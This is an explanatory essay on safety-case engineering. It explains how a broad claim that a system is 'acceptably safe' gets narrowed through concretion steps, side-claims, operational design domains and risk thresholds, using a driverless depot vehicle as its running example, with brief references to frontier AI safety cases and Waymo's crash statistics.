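# Narrowing Broad Safety Claims into Precise, Assessable Ones

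## What is a top-level safety claim, and why is "acceptably safe" hard to check?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by test results and other evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and weapons, and since 2024 AI researchers have been sketching them for the most capable AI models. The top-level claim is the statement that the whole argument has to establish. Often it is just that the system is "acceptably safe".

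The usual British definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry based on a defence standard. It requires a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that is valid, persuasive and clear enough to follow, and that concludes the system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". "Assurance case" is a wider term that also covers other properties, such as security. Safety cases formally entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, explains that operators in industries that adopted safety cases had previously claimed safety by meeting the regulator's list of requirements, but now have to make and defend their own argument.

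The organisation responsible for the risk normally writes the safety case, and somebody else judges it. In Britain, a licence condition requires nuclear operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The operator decides what goes into the case, and staff at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) use their own judgment to decide whether it is adequate. Defence projects divide the work among more people. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a contractor often develops the case, while an official with delegated responsibility for safety owns it and signs the report that summarises it. A safety committee reviews that report, along with an independent auditor if the project has appointed one. A "duty holder", usually in the military command that will operate the equipment, decides whether to use it.

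That decision is made more than once, since the Ministry wants an up-to-date report before user trials, before production, on entry into service and at disposal. The Ministry also accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion of a safety case, and leaves it to the duty holder to decide what to do then.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three kinds of part. Claims are statements about the system and its surroundings that are either true or false. Evidence consists of observations, tests and analyses. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of lower claims, gives reason to believe the claim above. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, whose method for building such cases goes by the name Assurance 2.0, use a small example about software testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, arrange it roughly as follows:

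- Claim: the process for testing the software is sound.
  - Subclaim: the test oracle (the means of judging whether each test came out right) is sound.
    - Evidence: engineers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system.
  - Subclaim: the test procedure is sound.
  - Subclaim: the software under test is the actual software.
  - Side-claim: nothing outside these three subclaims could make the testing unsound.

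Without the last line, the step from the three subclaims to the top claim is inductive. The subclaims support the conclusion, but all three could be true and the conclusion false, for example because somebody recorded the results wrongly. With the last line, the step is deductive, so if everything underneath is true, the conclusion must be true. This line is a side-claim, an extra claim that states the conditions under which the subclaims imply their parent. The doubt remains, but it is now about whether the side-claim is true, and the developers must find evidence for that too.

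A defeater is a specific doubt about some point in the tree. The evidence about the oracle invites one, because it concerns the previous version of the system. Suppose the requirements have changed a little since then. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true, and how likely if it were false, and compare the two with a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

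(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The value is positive for strong evidence and negative for counter-evidence. Here, an oracle that mishandles the new requirements could have done just as well on the old ones, so the two likelihoods are equal and the value is zero. The validation therefore gives no support to this claim until someone learns more about the oracle and the changes. This kind of defeater is called "undercutting" because it breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. A "rebutting" defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of the oracle passing faulty output. Developers can refute a defeater, change the system or the case to address it, or knowingly accept it as a residual risk.

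Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of argument step. They go back to Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, who derived their building blocks from an analysis of real cases. The short guide by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, lists them:

- Concretion supports a broad claim by a more precise version of it.
- Substitution supports a claim about one property or model of the system by a claim about another.
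- Decomposition splits a claim across components, requirements, hazards or some other set of parts.
- Calculation works out a value in the upper claim from values in the lower ones.
- Evidence incorporation ties a body of evidence to a claim about what somebody measured.

Each step of the argument should be deductive if possible. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) explains that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt, which nobody can investigate until it is stated. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly prefers deductive arguments to inductive ones, and ranks arguments from expert testimony or custom last.

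This rigour applies to the links between claims. Two people can still interpret the top-level claim differently and so disagree about what the tree of claims has proved, even if everything below the top level is faultless.

### What the two words leave open

According to Kelly, the purpose of a safety case is to argue that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". He says "acceptably" because absolute safety is unachievable, so the case has to show that the system is safe enough against some notion of tolerable risk. The case also has to specify a context because almost anything is unsafe if used in the wrong way. His example is a house-brick, which no one could argue is safe in general.

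*Writing Good Requirements* (2001), guidance from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineering, defines a requirement as verifiable if someone can confirm it by examination, analysis, test or demonstration. Statements with subjective words such as "easy" fail this test, and "acceptably" seems similarly subjective. The word also undermines the weighing of evidence described above, because an assessor who cannot say what a system that falls short of "acceptably safe" would look like cannot estimate how likely the evidence would be for such a system.

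The claim "the system is acceptably safe" leaves out a lot, including which system it covers. Kelly wants the safety case to specify the version and, if the system belongs to a larger configuration, the boundaries and interfaces that the argument covers. The claim's meaning also depends on who makes it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a fleet of driverless transport robots for which three firms each make a different top-level claim, though all three could word it as "acceptably safe". The supplier of a part claims certain safety properties for that part, the manufacturer claims acceptable safety for the fleet's intended use, and the operator claims it for its actual use of the fleet.

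Whether a system is acceptably safe also depends on where it is used. In another example from Adler and Klaes, an infrared camera detects workers by the body heat that shows through their clothes. The same camera could be adequate in one warehouse and dangerous in a cold store where everyone wears thick insulated clothing.

"Acceptably safe" also leaves unspecified what the system is safe from. Kelly notes that a safety case must list its exclusions, and mentions sabotage as one. A reader who does not know about that exclusion will think the claim covers more than it does.

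A claim that a system is "acceptably safe" is hard to check without a numerical target, because there is nothing to measure a shortfall against. Adler and Klaes give figures that illustrate this. For the most demanding grade of safety function, the standards set a target of between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Adler and Klaes estimated in 2022 that machine-learning models on common classification tasks got between one case in ten and one in a thousand wrong. A misclassification is not quite the same as a failure on demand, but these error rates are at least ten times what the target allows.

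A safety claim without a time limit becomes outdated. Kelly asks for the expected lifetime of the system, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns that systems once considered safe can become unsafe. The Ministry's reasons for revising a safety case include structural repairs, a new role for the equipment and use beyond its design life.

Finally, "acceptably safe" doesn't specify who must find the risk acceptable. In the Ministry's procedure, the risk a project may endorse depends on how much the duty holder is willing to take on. If a risk is still "Unacceptable" after every practicable reduction, the duty holder and senior officials can agree in writing to take it anyway, for instance out of military necessity. The same vehicle could therefore be acceptable in combat and unacceptable on exercise. People who live beside the training ground might apply another standard.

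These gaps are of three kinds, and each needs a different repair. Some are vague terms. "Acceptably" has no sharp limit, so at some risk levels careful people can't say whether it applies, and the author needs to set a limit. Others are ambiguous terms, which have several distinct meanings, so the reader has to guess which one the author intended. "Safe" may mean free of accidents, or free of both accidents and deliberate attacks, and the author has to choose. The rest are missing details, such as the version number or the site, which somebody just has to fill in. Setting a limit doesn't remove ambiguity. For example, "fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands" has a sharp limit, but it remains ambiguous until the author says whether a failure is dangerous only when it injures someone.

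Kelly points out that acceptable safety is rarely completely undefined. Within an industry, and for a given class of system, it has come to be defined over the years by codes, requirements and tolerable probabilities for accidents of a given severity. An aerospace engineer who writes "acceptably safe" to an aerospace regulator may be using shorthand for a number that both know. This shorthand works well in an old industry with settled criteria, but much less well for a new kind of system or for readers outside the industry.

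### One body of evidence, two verdicts

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an everyday case from a tutorial by Holloway. A teenager, Jon, asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants a case for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. The case has four supports: Tim has met all the legal requirements for driving, he has never been in an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing is going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual.

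Suppose Jon's mother reads the case too, and both parents accept all four points. The father takes "a safe driver" to mean one who is no more dangerous than other licensed drivers of Tim's age. The evidence is good by that standard, so he says yes. The mother takes it to mean someone as safe as she is when she drives Jon herself. She says no, because a licence and a short clean record are poor evidence of that. A new driver who crashes next week may have the same record today.

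The parents agree on every fact in the case, and neither parent has made a mistake in reasoning. They disagree because the comparison is ambiguous, so further testimonials to Tim's character would be unlikely to bring them together. (If both had compared Tim with his peers but differed over how much worse than average he might be, the problem would have been vagueness.) Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts develop a separate theory of driving safety among young men, with statistics and risk factors, for the case to cite. That would be a great improvement on four plausible headings, but the parents would still have to agree on which comparison to look up.

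Professions are similarly divided over AI. Feakins and colleagues, who write from the safety-engineering side, argue that much of the safety-case work on frontier models counts a model as safe to deploy because its developer cannot find problems with it at release. In aerospace, they say, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument. They grant that some of the AI work touches on earlier stages. Even so, if release tests found no problems with a model, one side might approve it while the other kept asking for its design history.

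### Why the broad wording survives

The best reason to start with a general safety claim is that the decision-maker has to answer the question "is it safe enough?" A duty holder must either let people use the equipment or stop them, and a report of full test coverage is not enough to decide which. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that what engineers can measure directly, such as the percentage of objects a vision system identifies correctly, is generally far from the property people want assurance about, such as the safety of a driverless car. Their method therefore keeps the general claim at the top and makes it more precise in the steps beneath.

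A less creditable reason for using the broad wording is that it commits authors to very little. If the system fails, whoever signed "acceptably safe" can reply that this was among the risks accepted. A claim about the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a protective system fails when called on to act, commits the author to more. Suppose the author claims a pfd below one in 10,000, and the system then fails three times in its first thousand demands. If the claim were true and the failures independent, the probability of three or more failures would be at most about one in 6,500, so the author would have to withdraw the claim or explain what went wrong.

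## What must a safety claim state before it can be assessed?

A claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands can turn out to be false because it limits something engineers can count. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about limits on the values of a property and limits on the uncertainty that the values fall within them (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*). For example, a claim might state that a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h stops within four metres in at least 999 of every 1,000 emergency stops. The property is the stopping distance, the limit on its values is four metres, and the limit on the uncertainty is one longer stop in 1,000.

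A claim can look true or false and still be impossible to assess. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends single, unambiguous statements such as "Component A has no critical failure modes", which one critical failure mode would refute. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from Adelard, the consultancy that developed the CAE notation, gives a less helpful example, "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation", which specifies the phase but does not define "adequately".

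The part of ISO/IEC 15026 on assurance cases, *Systems and software engineering*, sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of a case but none for the quality of those contents. A case can therefore comply with the standard even if nobody can test its top-level claim.

### What the claim has to specify

An assessor needs to find eight things in the claim or the documents it cites: the system, the environment and users, the property, the harms, the threshold, the permitted uncertainty, the duration, and the decision the claim supports. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide an example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which they wrote for a UK defence laboratory. One of the machines they had in mind was a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, but not over marsh or minefields. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell ten of these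 vehicles to an army depot and has so far claimed only that they are acceptably safe.

The depot needs to know what counts as part of the vehicle. The vehicle relies on maps, satellite positioning and telecommunications that its owners may not control, and on technicians who repair and refuel it. If it hits a wall because its map is outdated, the manufacturer can reply that the map was never part of the system, though the depot had assumed it was. The claim must also state the software version, because the vehicles will probably need regular updates. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend binding test results to the versions of the software and requirements used in the tests, for example with a cryptographic checksum. An assessor can then see if the tests ran on version 4.1 but the claim is about version 4.2.

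A safety claim should state the system's operating environment. The UK Ministry of Defence considers "System X is acceptably Safe" less powerful than the same sentence with "to operate within Operating Concept Y" added, and wants a reference to a document that describes Y. Without that description, engineers may design for the wrong surroundings. Adler and Klaes give the example of robots in open work yards, where bicycles and many other objects move around. The robots' evasive manoeuvres may not suit a kind of moving object that the engineers did not know about. The claim should also state who will use the system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues assume that qualified technicians service the vehicles, and want the safety case to take account of any user without specific training. A claim that assumes trained staff does not cover a depot that relies on untrained volunteers.

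*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) treats claims, arguments and evidence as assertions about properties of objects in specific environments, and lists consistency among the three as something for software to check. For example, a test of a vehicle on dry concrete is not evidence for a claim about the same vehicle on wet grass, but the mismatch is visible only if both the test report and the claim name the surface.

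The property needs terms that people can apply in the same way. In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) warns against assuming that a word is clear because everyone uses it. His example is an airline's software, where it may be unclear whether a cancelled flight still counts as a "flight". "Collision" is similarly unclear at the depot, where one person might count a wing mirror brushing a sleeve and another might count only injuries. Jackson observes that people can be unsure whether one car hit another, but not whether somebody hit a key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the keyboard to make that clear. The depot could make "collision" clearer by counting only contacts after which someone needs medical treatment.

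A low collision rate does not rule out other harms, such as loads that fall on people or batteries that catch fire. The claim therefore needs to list the harms it covers and the people who might suffer them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues give a sample requirement that the system "shall limit the risk of injury or death for non-involved persons". Read literally, this does not cover the technicians, because they are involved.

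They also recommend defining as clear a threshold of acceptability as possible, because it may be impossible to guarantee that a system with machine learning always meets its requirements. The author has to justify the threshold in a concretion step and choose its unit carefully. A vehicle that stands idle for most of the day will have few collisions per hour even if it has many per kilometre.

A threshold without a limit on uncertainty can make weak evidence look decisive. Suppose the vehicle must detect at least 99 out of 100 people who step in front of it, and it detects exactly that many in a test of 100. A detector that really misses three people in every hundred would do at least that well about one time in five. In a test of 100,000 people, it would be practically impossible for that detector to reach 99%. If the claim does not state how sure the depot has to be, the manufacturer can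 choose the small test.

How long a safety claim is meant to hold affects what evidence the manufacturer must provide. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues split their top-level argument into two halves, first that the vehicle meets its requirements at deployment and second that it continues to meet them in service. Trials before delivery mainly support the first half. Evidence for the second comes from monitoring, maintenance and control of changes, and an author can leave that half out if the claim states no duration.

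A claim may be good enough for one decision but not for another. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues expect new systems to move from trials through phases of operation with various limitations. A modest claim might justify trials behind a fence, where everyone present has agreed to take part, but be far too weak to justify unescorted driving among staff. Their definition of "acceptably safe" does specify a decision, because it requires everyone responsible to have met the safety requirements adequately enough for the duty holders to sign them off. But the definition still relies on the word "adequately", and it works only if the requirements are complete and describe the right thing.

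### Why a precise claim about the machine is not enough

Software engineers can easily write requirements that describe the wrong thing, because the software is the part they know best. Jackson separates three kinds of statement. A requirement, *R*, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. A specification, *S*, describes what the machine must do at the points where it touches the world, such as its sensors and switches. An environment assertion, *E*, describes how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The engineer has to show that

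E, S ⊢ R

which means that *R* follows logically from *E* and *S* together.

In Jackson's lift example, the customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the controller can only switch a motor and read sensors, so it depends on facts about the equipment. The sensor at each floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches after the controller switches the motor off. The specification can therefore simply require the controller to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on. At that moment the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and it stops 0.25 inches below.

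Now suppose that worn machinery lets the car coast for 14 inches instead of 8. The controller still switches the motor off at the same point, so the car stops 5.75 inches above the floor, where a passenger may step out and fall. A very precise claim about this controller might be that it switches the motor off within ten milliseconds of the sensor signal and misses at most one signal in a billion. That claim is true both before and after the wear, so an assessor cannot tell from it whether the lift is safe.

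Jackson insists that *R* must follow from *E* and *S* with no further knowledge of the environment. Assuming "if *E* and *S* are true, then *R* is true" would not be enough, because that would add another statement about the world, which might be false. Assurance 2.0 addresses the same danger with side-claims. The argument must include the coasting distance as a claim with its own evidence, perhaps from regular measurements of the lift.

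The environment assertion must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, which may differ from the world the engineers studied. Jackson says traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For example, depot staff may learn that the driverless vehicles always stop for people, and start walking out in front of the vehicles.

Jackson and Pamela Zave developed this approach together and set it out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave sums up its lesson by saying that the environment is not just the most important thing about requirements but "the only thing". A safety claim likewise has to concern people and their surroundings, no matter how much of its evidence comes from the machine.

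### Operational design domains

Engineers of automated vehicles have a formal way to state an environment. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" (ODD) for the operating conditions in which a driving system is meant to function. These can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the surrounding traffic. For the depot, the ODD might be:

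- Area: inside the depot fence.
- Surface: paved road or mown grass, without ice or standing water.
- Light and weather: daylight, with visibility of at least 100 metres.
- Speed: up to 20 km/h.
- Other traffic: pedestrians, bicycles, and vehicles with human drivers.

The vehicle is inside its ODD only when all five conditions hold. An assessor can then work out whether the safety claim applied to each recorded journey, which would be impossible if the claim just mentioned "normal depot conditions".

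A safety claim needs environment assertions as well as an ODD. The ODD fixes where the claim applies, and the assertions state what the engineers believe about the world inside it, for example that tyres grip wet grass well enough for the vehicle to stop within four metres. Logs can show that a vehicle was on wet grass in daylight, but someone still has to measure the grip.

An ODD contains only the conditions that somebody thought of, so the problem that Adler and Klaes describe in open work yards remains. Authors can also make a claim easier to defend by shrinking the ODD. If the depot does half of its driving after dark, a claim limited to daylight could be true and well supported but leave half of the driving without a safety claim. The vehicle, or whoever supervises it, also needs a way to notice that the vehicle is leaving the ODD and something safe to do when it does.

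### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

The claims "the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands" and "we are 99% sure that the system has no critical fault" both contain a number, but only the first number describes the system. The system either has a critical fault or it doesn't, and the 99% is how strongly the engineers believe that it doesn't.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the difference with the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunny days have been wrong one time in 20. The forecaster might say that tomorrow will be sunny and add "I am 95% confident". The 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, and it would still make sense if the forecast itself contained a probability, such as a 70% chance of rain.

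Confusing the two numbers can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the engineers are right to be 99% sure, and the critical fault, if it exists, would make the system fail on one demand in 20. The chance of failure on any one demand is then 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. This is five times the limit of one in 10,000, even though "99% sure of no critical fault" may sound like the stronger assurance. The risks also have different patterns, because a design fault in the software would be present in every copy and so affect the whole fleet.

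A single claim can involve both numbers. If testers put a system through 30,000 independent and realistic demands without a failure, they can report 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000, because a system at or above that limit would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. After about 46,000 clean demands they can report 99%. The claim is the same, and only the confidence has grown. (This is confidence in the statistician's sense. Bloomfield and Rushby use the word for a degree of belief, which also depends on how plausible the claim was before the tests.)

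Authors can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues contrast a strong claim, that an AI system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker one, that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. Confidence in the strong claim will probably be lower. The weaker claim seems better to me only because an assessor can see how much risk it allows, so it has to state the figures.

 

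Bloomfield and Rushby suggest stating a probability in the claim and justifying it within the argument when the aim is to establish one. Confidence calculated outside the argument is hard to keep high. Barrett and colleagues examined a small, seven-component fragment of a safety case in which every component had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Their calculation treats the components as independent, and a full safety case has many more than seven.

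### Naming an observation that would show the claim false

A quick way to check whether a claim is ready for assessment is to try to name an observation that would show it to be false. The manufacturer's claim about the depot vehicles might go through three versions.

No observation clearly refutes the claim "The vehicles are acceptably safe," because after any accident the manufacturer can say that the risk of it was among those accepted.

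The claim **"The vehicles are acceptably safe to carry stores inside the depot in daylight"** now covers an accident at noon but not one at night. Nobody can say how many accidents at noon would be too many, so the depot knows which observations are relevant but not which would settle whether the claim is true.

The manufacturer claims with 95% confidence that "for twelve months from entry into service, model T vehicles with software version 4.2, serviced by qualified technicians and operating within the ODD, will hit people hard enough to require medical treatment less than once per million kilometres." It offers this claim in support of a decision to let the vehicles drive without an escort. Falling loads and battery fires need separate claims.

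Two such collisions in the first 50,000 kilometres would be strong evidence against the third version. If the claim were true and the collisions independent, the probability of two or more would be at most about one in 800. A single collision would be worrying but could be bad luck, since its probability could be as high as about one in 20. The depot and the manufacturer should agree beforehand on how many collisions will refute the claim, because afterwards the manufacturer will be tempted to attribute any number to bad luck.

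A claim that can be tested against experience may still have little evidence behind it. If the ten vehicles together drive 50,000 kilometres in their first year without hitting anyone, this only weakly supports the claim, because vehicles ten times as dangerous as it allows would do the same about 60% of the time. To reach 95% confidence from driving alone, the depot would need about three million kilometres without such a collision, which would take 60 years at that rate. The manufacturer therefore has to get most of its evidence from other sources.

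## How does a concretion step turn a broad claim into a precise one?

The question at the depot is whether the vehicles are acceptably safe, but the manufacturer's claim is about collisions per million kilometres. A concretion step connects the two by giving the broad term a precise meaning. For example, "safe" might become a limit on the probability of certain losses, and "secure" might become the ability to withstand a list of threats. Bloomfield and Netkachova hoped that a standard set of building blocks, including concretion, would make claims more precise.

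Concretion steps usually come near the top of the tree. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a typical argument that first makes the general claims precise, then works down to claims about designs and implementations, and finally reaches the evidence. A mistake in a concretion step is therefore serious, because the people building the argument may then gather excellent evidence for the wrong claim.

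### The logic of the step

Call the broad claim C, the precise claim S and the side-claim W. Bloomfield and Rushby require that

W ⊃ (S ⊃ C), which is equivalent to (W ∧ S) ⊃ C

where ⊃ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". In their example, C is that the system is correct, and S is that it satisfies its high-level requirements. W then has to rule out every way in which a system could satisfy those requirements and still be incorrect. Bloomfield and colleagues divide a side-claim of this kind into three parts: the requirements are well-defined, they are complete, and they are valid, so that they capture the property people care about.

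The precise claim has to imply the broad one. It is easy to get this backwards, because people naturally think about "safe" by listing things that are true of any safe system. For example, if the depot's vehicles are acceptably safe, then their brakes work. But working brakes give little support to the claim that the vehicles are safe, because a vehicle with perfect brakes may still fail to detect people.

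The rules for commercial aircraft, for example, require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. From the rule and this figure, they conclude that the critical failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion per hour.

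The rule does not always follow from the number. An aircraft type that makes 100 million flights spends 150 million hours in the air. At exactly one failure per billion hours, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14%, so perhaps one could say that nobody expects it. With a billion flights, the chance rises to about 78%. An argument from the number to the rule would therefore need either a side-claim that the fleet will stay small enough or a stricter number.

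The precise claim may also be stronger than the broad one. Bloomfield and colleagues describe their side-claim as justifying the "equivalence" of the two claims, but the logic only requires that the precise claim imply the broad one. A manufacturer that claims more than it has to will still have a valid argument, but some acceptable systems will fail the precise test. If S turns out to be false, C loses its support but has not been shown to be false. Early collisions might disprove the manufacturer's precise claim, and the depot might still prefer the vehicles to forklift trucks that injure someone every month, but justifying that preference would require a new argument.

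Testing the system cannot fix a faulty concretion step. Bloomfield and Rushby treat reasoning steps as a priori premises, which people accept because they understand the justification. People believe an evidence step because of observations. Three million kilometres without a collision would be good evidence for S, but it would not answer someone who thinks S is about the wrong thing.

That person has probably noticed a missing condition, M, such that W, M and S together would imply C when W and S alone do not. In a decomposition step the author can add M as another subclaim, but a concretion step has only one subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two ways round this. If the vehicles' safety case covers daylight and a reviewer points out that the depot also wants to use them at night, the author could go below the faulty step and rework the argument there to include a claim about driving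 at night. Or the author could admit that the existing argument supports only a weaker claim, "acceptably safe in daylight", and add a new step above it that combines this with a separate claim about the night. The second repair leaves most of the old case unchanged. I also expect it to be more honest, because the author writes down the weaker claim where everyone can see it.

 

### One broad claim in four stages

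Changing one aspect of a claim at a time is clearer than making everything precise in a single step, because a single step leaves one side-claim to cover several unrelated doubts. The table does this for the collision part of the depot's claim, starting from "The depot's vehicles are acceptably safe as regards collisions". Each claim supports the one above it, given the side-claim in the same row.

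| What becomes precise | The claim after the step | The side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The risk that the depot's vehicles hit people hard enough to require medical treatment is acceptable. | No other kind of collision could make the vehicles unacceptable. |
| System | That risk is acceptable for model T vehicles with software version 4.2, serviced by qualified technicians. | The depot will run no other vehicles or versions, and nobody else will service them. |
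| Environment | That risk is acceptable while those vehicles operate within their operational design domain (ODD). | The vehicles stay within the ODD, or leave it only in ways that add no significant risk. |
| Threshold | Within the ODD, those vehicles cause such collisions less than once per million kilometres. | Any rate below that limit is acceptable at this depot. |

Different people can challenge different rows. A storekeeper might object to the first side-claim because a vehicle that rams a fuel tank could be unacceptable even if nobody needs a doctor. A technician might know that the depot plans to install version 4.3 in the spring, which would make the second side-claim false. The third would fail if ice formed during a journey and the vehicle had no safe way to stop. None of these objections concerns the collision rate, and people could easily miss them if the claim were narrowed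 in a single large step.

The first three side-claims are largely about facts, and the author can support them with evidence about the depot. The fourth requires someone to judge that the limit is acceptable, and it is not obvious who that should be.

### Who may decide what "acceptable" means

The manufacturer should not choose the limit alone, because it profits from the sale while the depot's staff bear the risk. It can propose a number, but it needs grounds independent of its own preferences. Safety engineers usually look for these grounds in the law, standards, comparisons with existing systems, or published limits on tolerable risk.

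British law gives employers a method for judging how far to reduce risk, rather than a numerical limit. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires them to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had explained that this means weighing the risk against the cost, time and trouble of reducing it. An employer may stop reducing the risk only when the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction achieved. Engineers call the resulting level of risk ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". For driverless cars on public roads, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead uses a comparison, requiring the government's safety principles to aim for safety at least equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers.

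A standard can supply the number that the law leaves out, as long as the system is the kind the standard was written for. The aviation figure, for example, would be a strange choice for a vehicle at 20 km/h. Comparison with an existing system works well when that system has a long record. French railway engineers have a principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The side-claim must then be that the old system was acceptable and that people will use the new one in a similar way. If the depot's forklifts were too dangerous, vehicles that are only as safe as the forklifts will also be too dangerous.

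The best-known tolerability limits in Britain come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for workplace safety. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The boundaries are stated as an individual's risk of death per year:

- 1 in 1,000: the upper limit of the tolerable region for workers.
- 1 in 10,000: the upper limit for members of the public on whom somebody imposes the risk.
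- 1 in 1,000,000: the level below which the risk is broadly acceptable for both groups.

HSE chose the first figure as roughly the most risk that any large group of workers could be expected to tolerate for much of their working lives. The last figure is tiny compared with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime. HSE also suggested that a single accident that kills 50 or more people should have an estimated frequency of no more than 1 in 5,000 per year.

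The figures are 25 years old, but regulators still use them. The ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014, last revised in 2020) apply the same figures, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, to the risk of death from accidents for people outside a nuclear site. HSE presents its figures as guidelines rather than rigid limits, and notes that most industries keep risks well below the upper figures.

It is a common mistake to treat the upper limit as the definition of "acceptable". A risk in the tolerable region is tolerable only if it is also ALARP. A concretion step from "acceptable" to "below 1 in 1,000 per year" therefore needs a side-claim that nothing more is reasonably practicable, and that may well be harder to establish than the number. (Bloomfield and Rushby have suggested that a similar set of regions might be useful for doubts about a safety case, running from negligible doubt to an unacceptable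 lack of confidence.)

Applying HSE's figures to the depot reveals a gap in the fourth row of the table. The ten vehicles drive a total of 50,000 kilometres a year, so one collision per million kilometres means one every 20 years. Suppose one such collision in 20 is fatal, and 40 people work on foot around the vehicles. If they share the risk equally, each has a yearly risk of death of 1 in 16,000, well inside the tolerable region. But if a gatekeeper stands where the vehicles turn and bears half of the total risk, the gatekeeper's risk is 1 in 800, which is above the upper limit for workers. The collision rate is the same in both cases, so a side-claim that any rate below the limit is acceptable also has to address how the risk is spread.

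### Automated driving: a better average and the people behind it

Companies that run driverless taxis face the gatekeeper's problem on a much larger scale. Their usual top-level claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. The standard defines an unreasonable risk as one that people would judge unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts. This definition explains one vague term with another, so each company has to work out for itself how to turn the claim into something it can measure.

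Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues. The paper takes the absence of unreasonable risk as the top-level goal and looks for hazards in the vehicle's architecture, its behaviour on the road, and its operation in service. It assesses the goal against multiple acceptance criteria rather than reducing it to a single number. These criteria distinguish, among other things, how severe a possible injury is, whether the vehicle started a conflict or responded to one, and whether the question concerns a single event or total risk. A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), sets out criteria for approving a new software release, including predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, and cybersecurity.

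The best-known figure compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. The latest version covers about 271 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (55 fewer crashes) and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer).

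These figures imply that average drivers would have had about 58 of the serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about three. Luck may explain some of the gap, because three is a small number. But a fleet that averaged nine over that distance would have three or fewer only about one time in 50, and nine would still be more than 80% below the human figure. Waymo publishes the comparison and has an interest in the result, but errors in the benchmark would have to be very large to reverse the result.

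A concretion step would replace the broad claim C, that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, with the precise claim S, that they have fewer serious crashes per mile than average human drivers in the same areas. The step relies on a side-claim W, that any driver who does better than the average human on this measure poses no unreasonable risk. Almost all of the published data bears on S, while the controversy is mainly about W.

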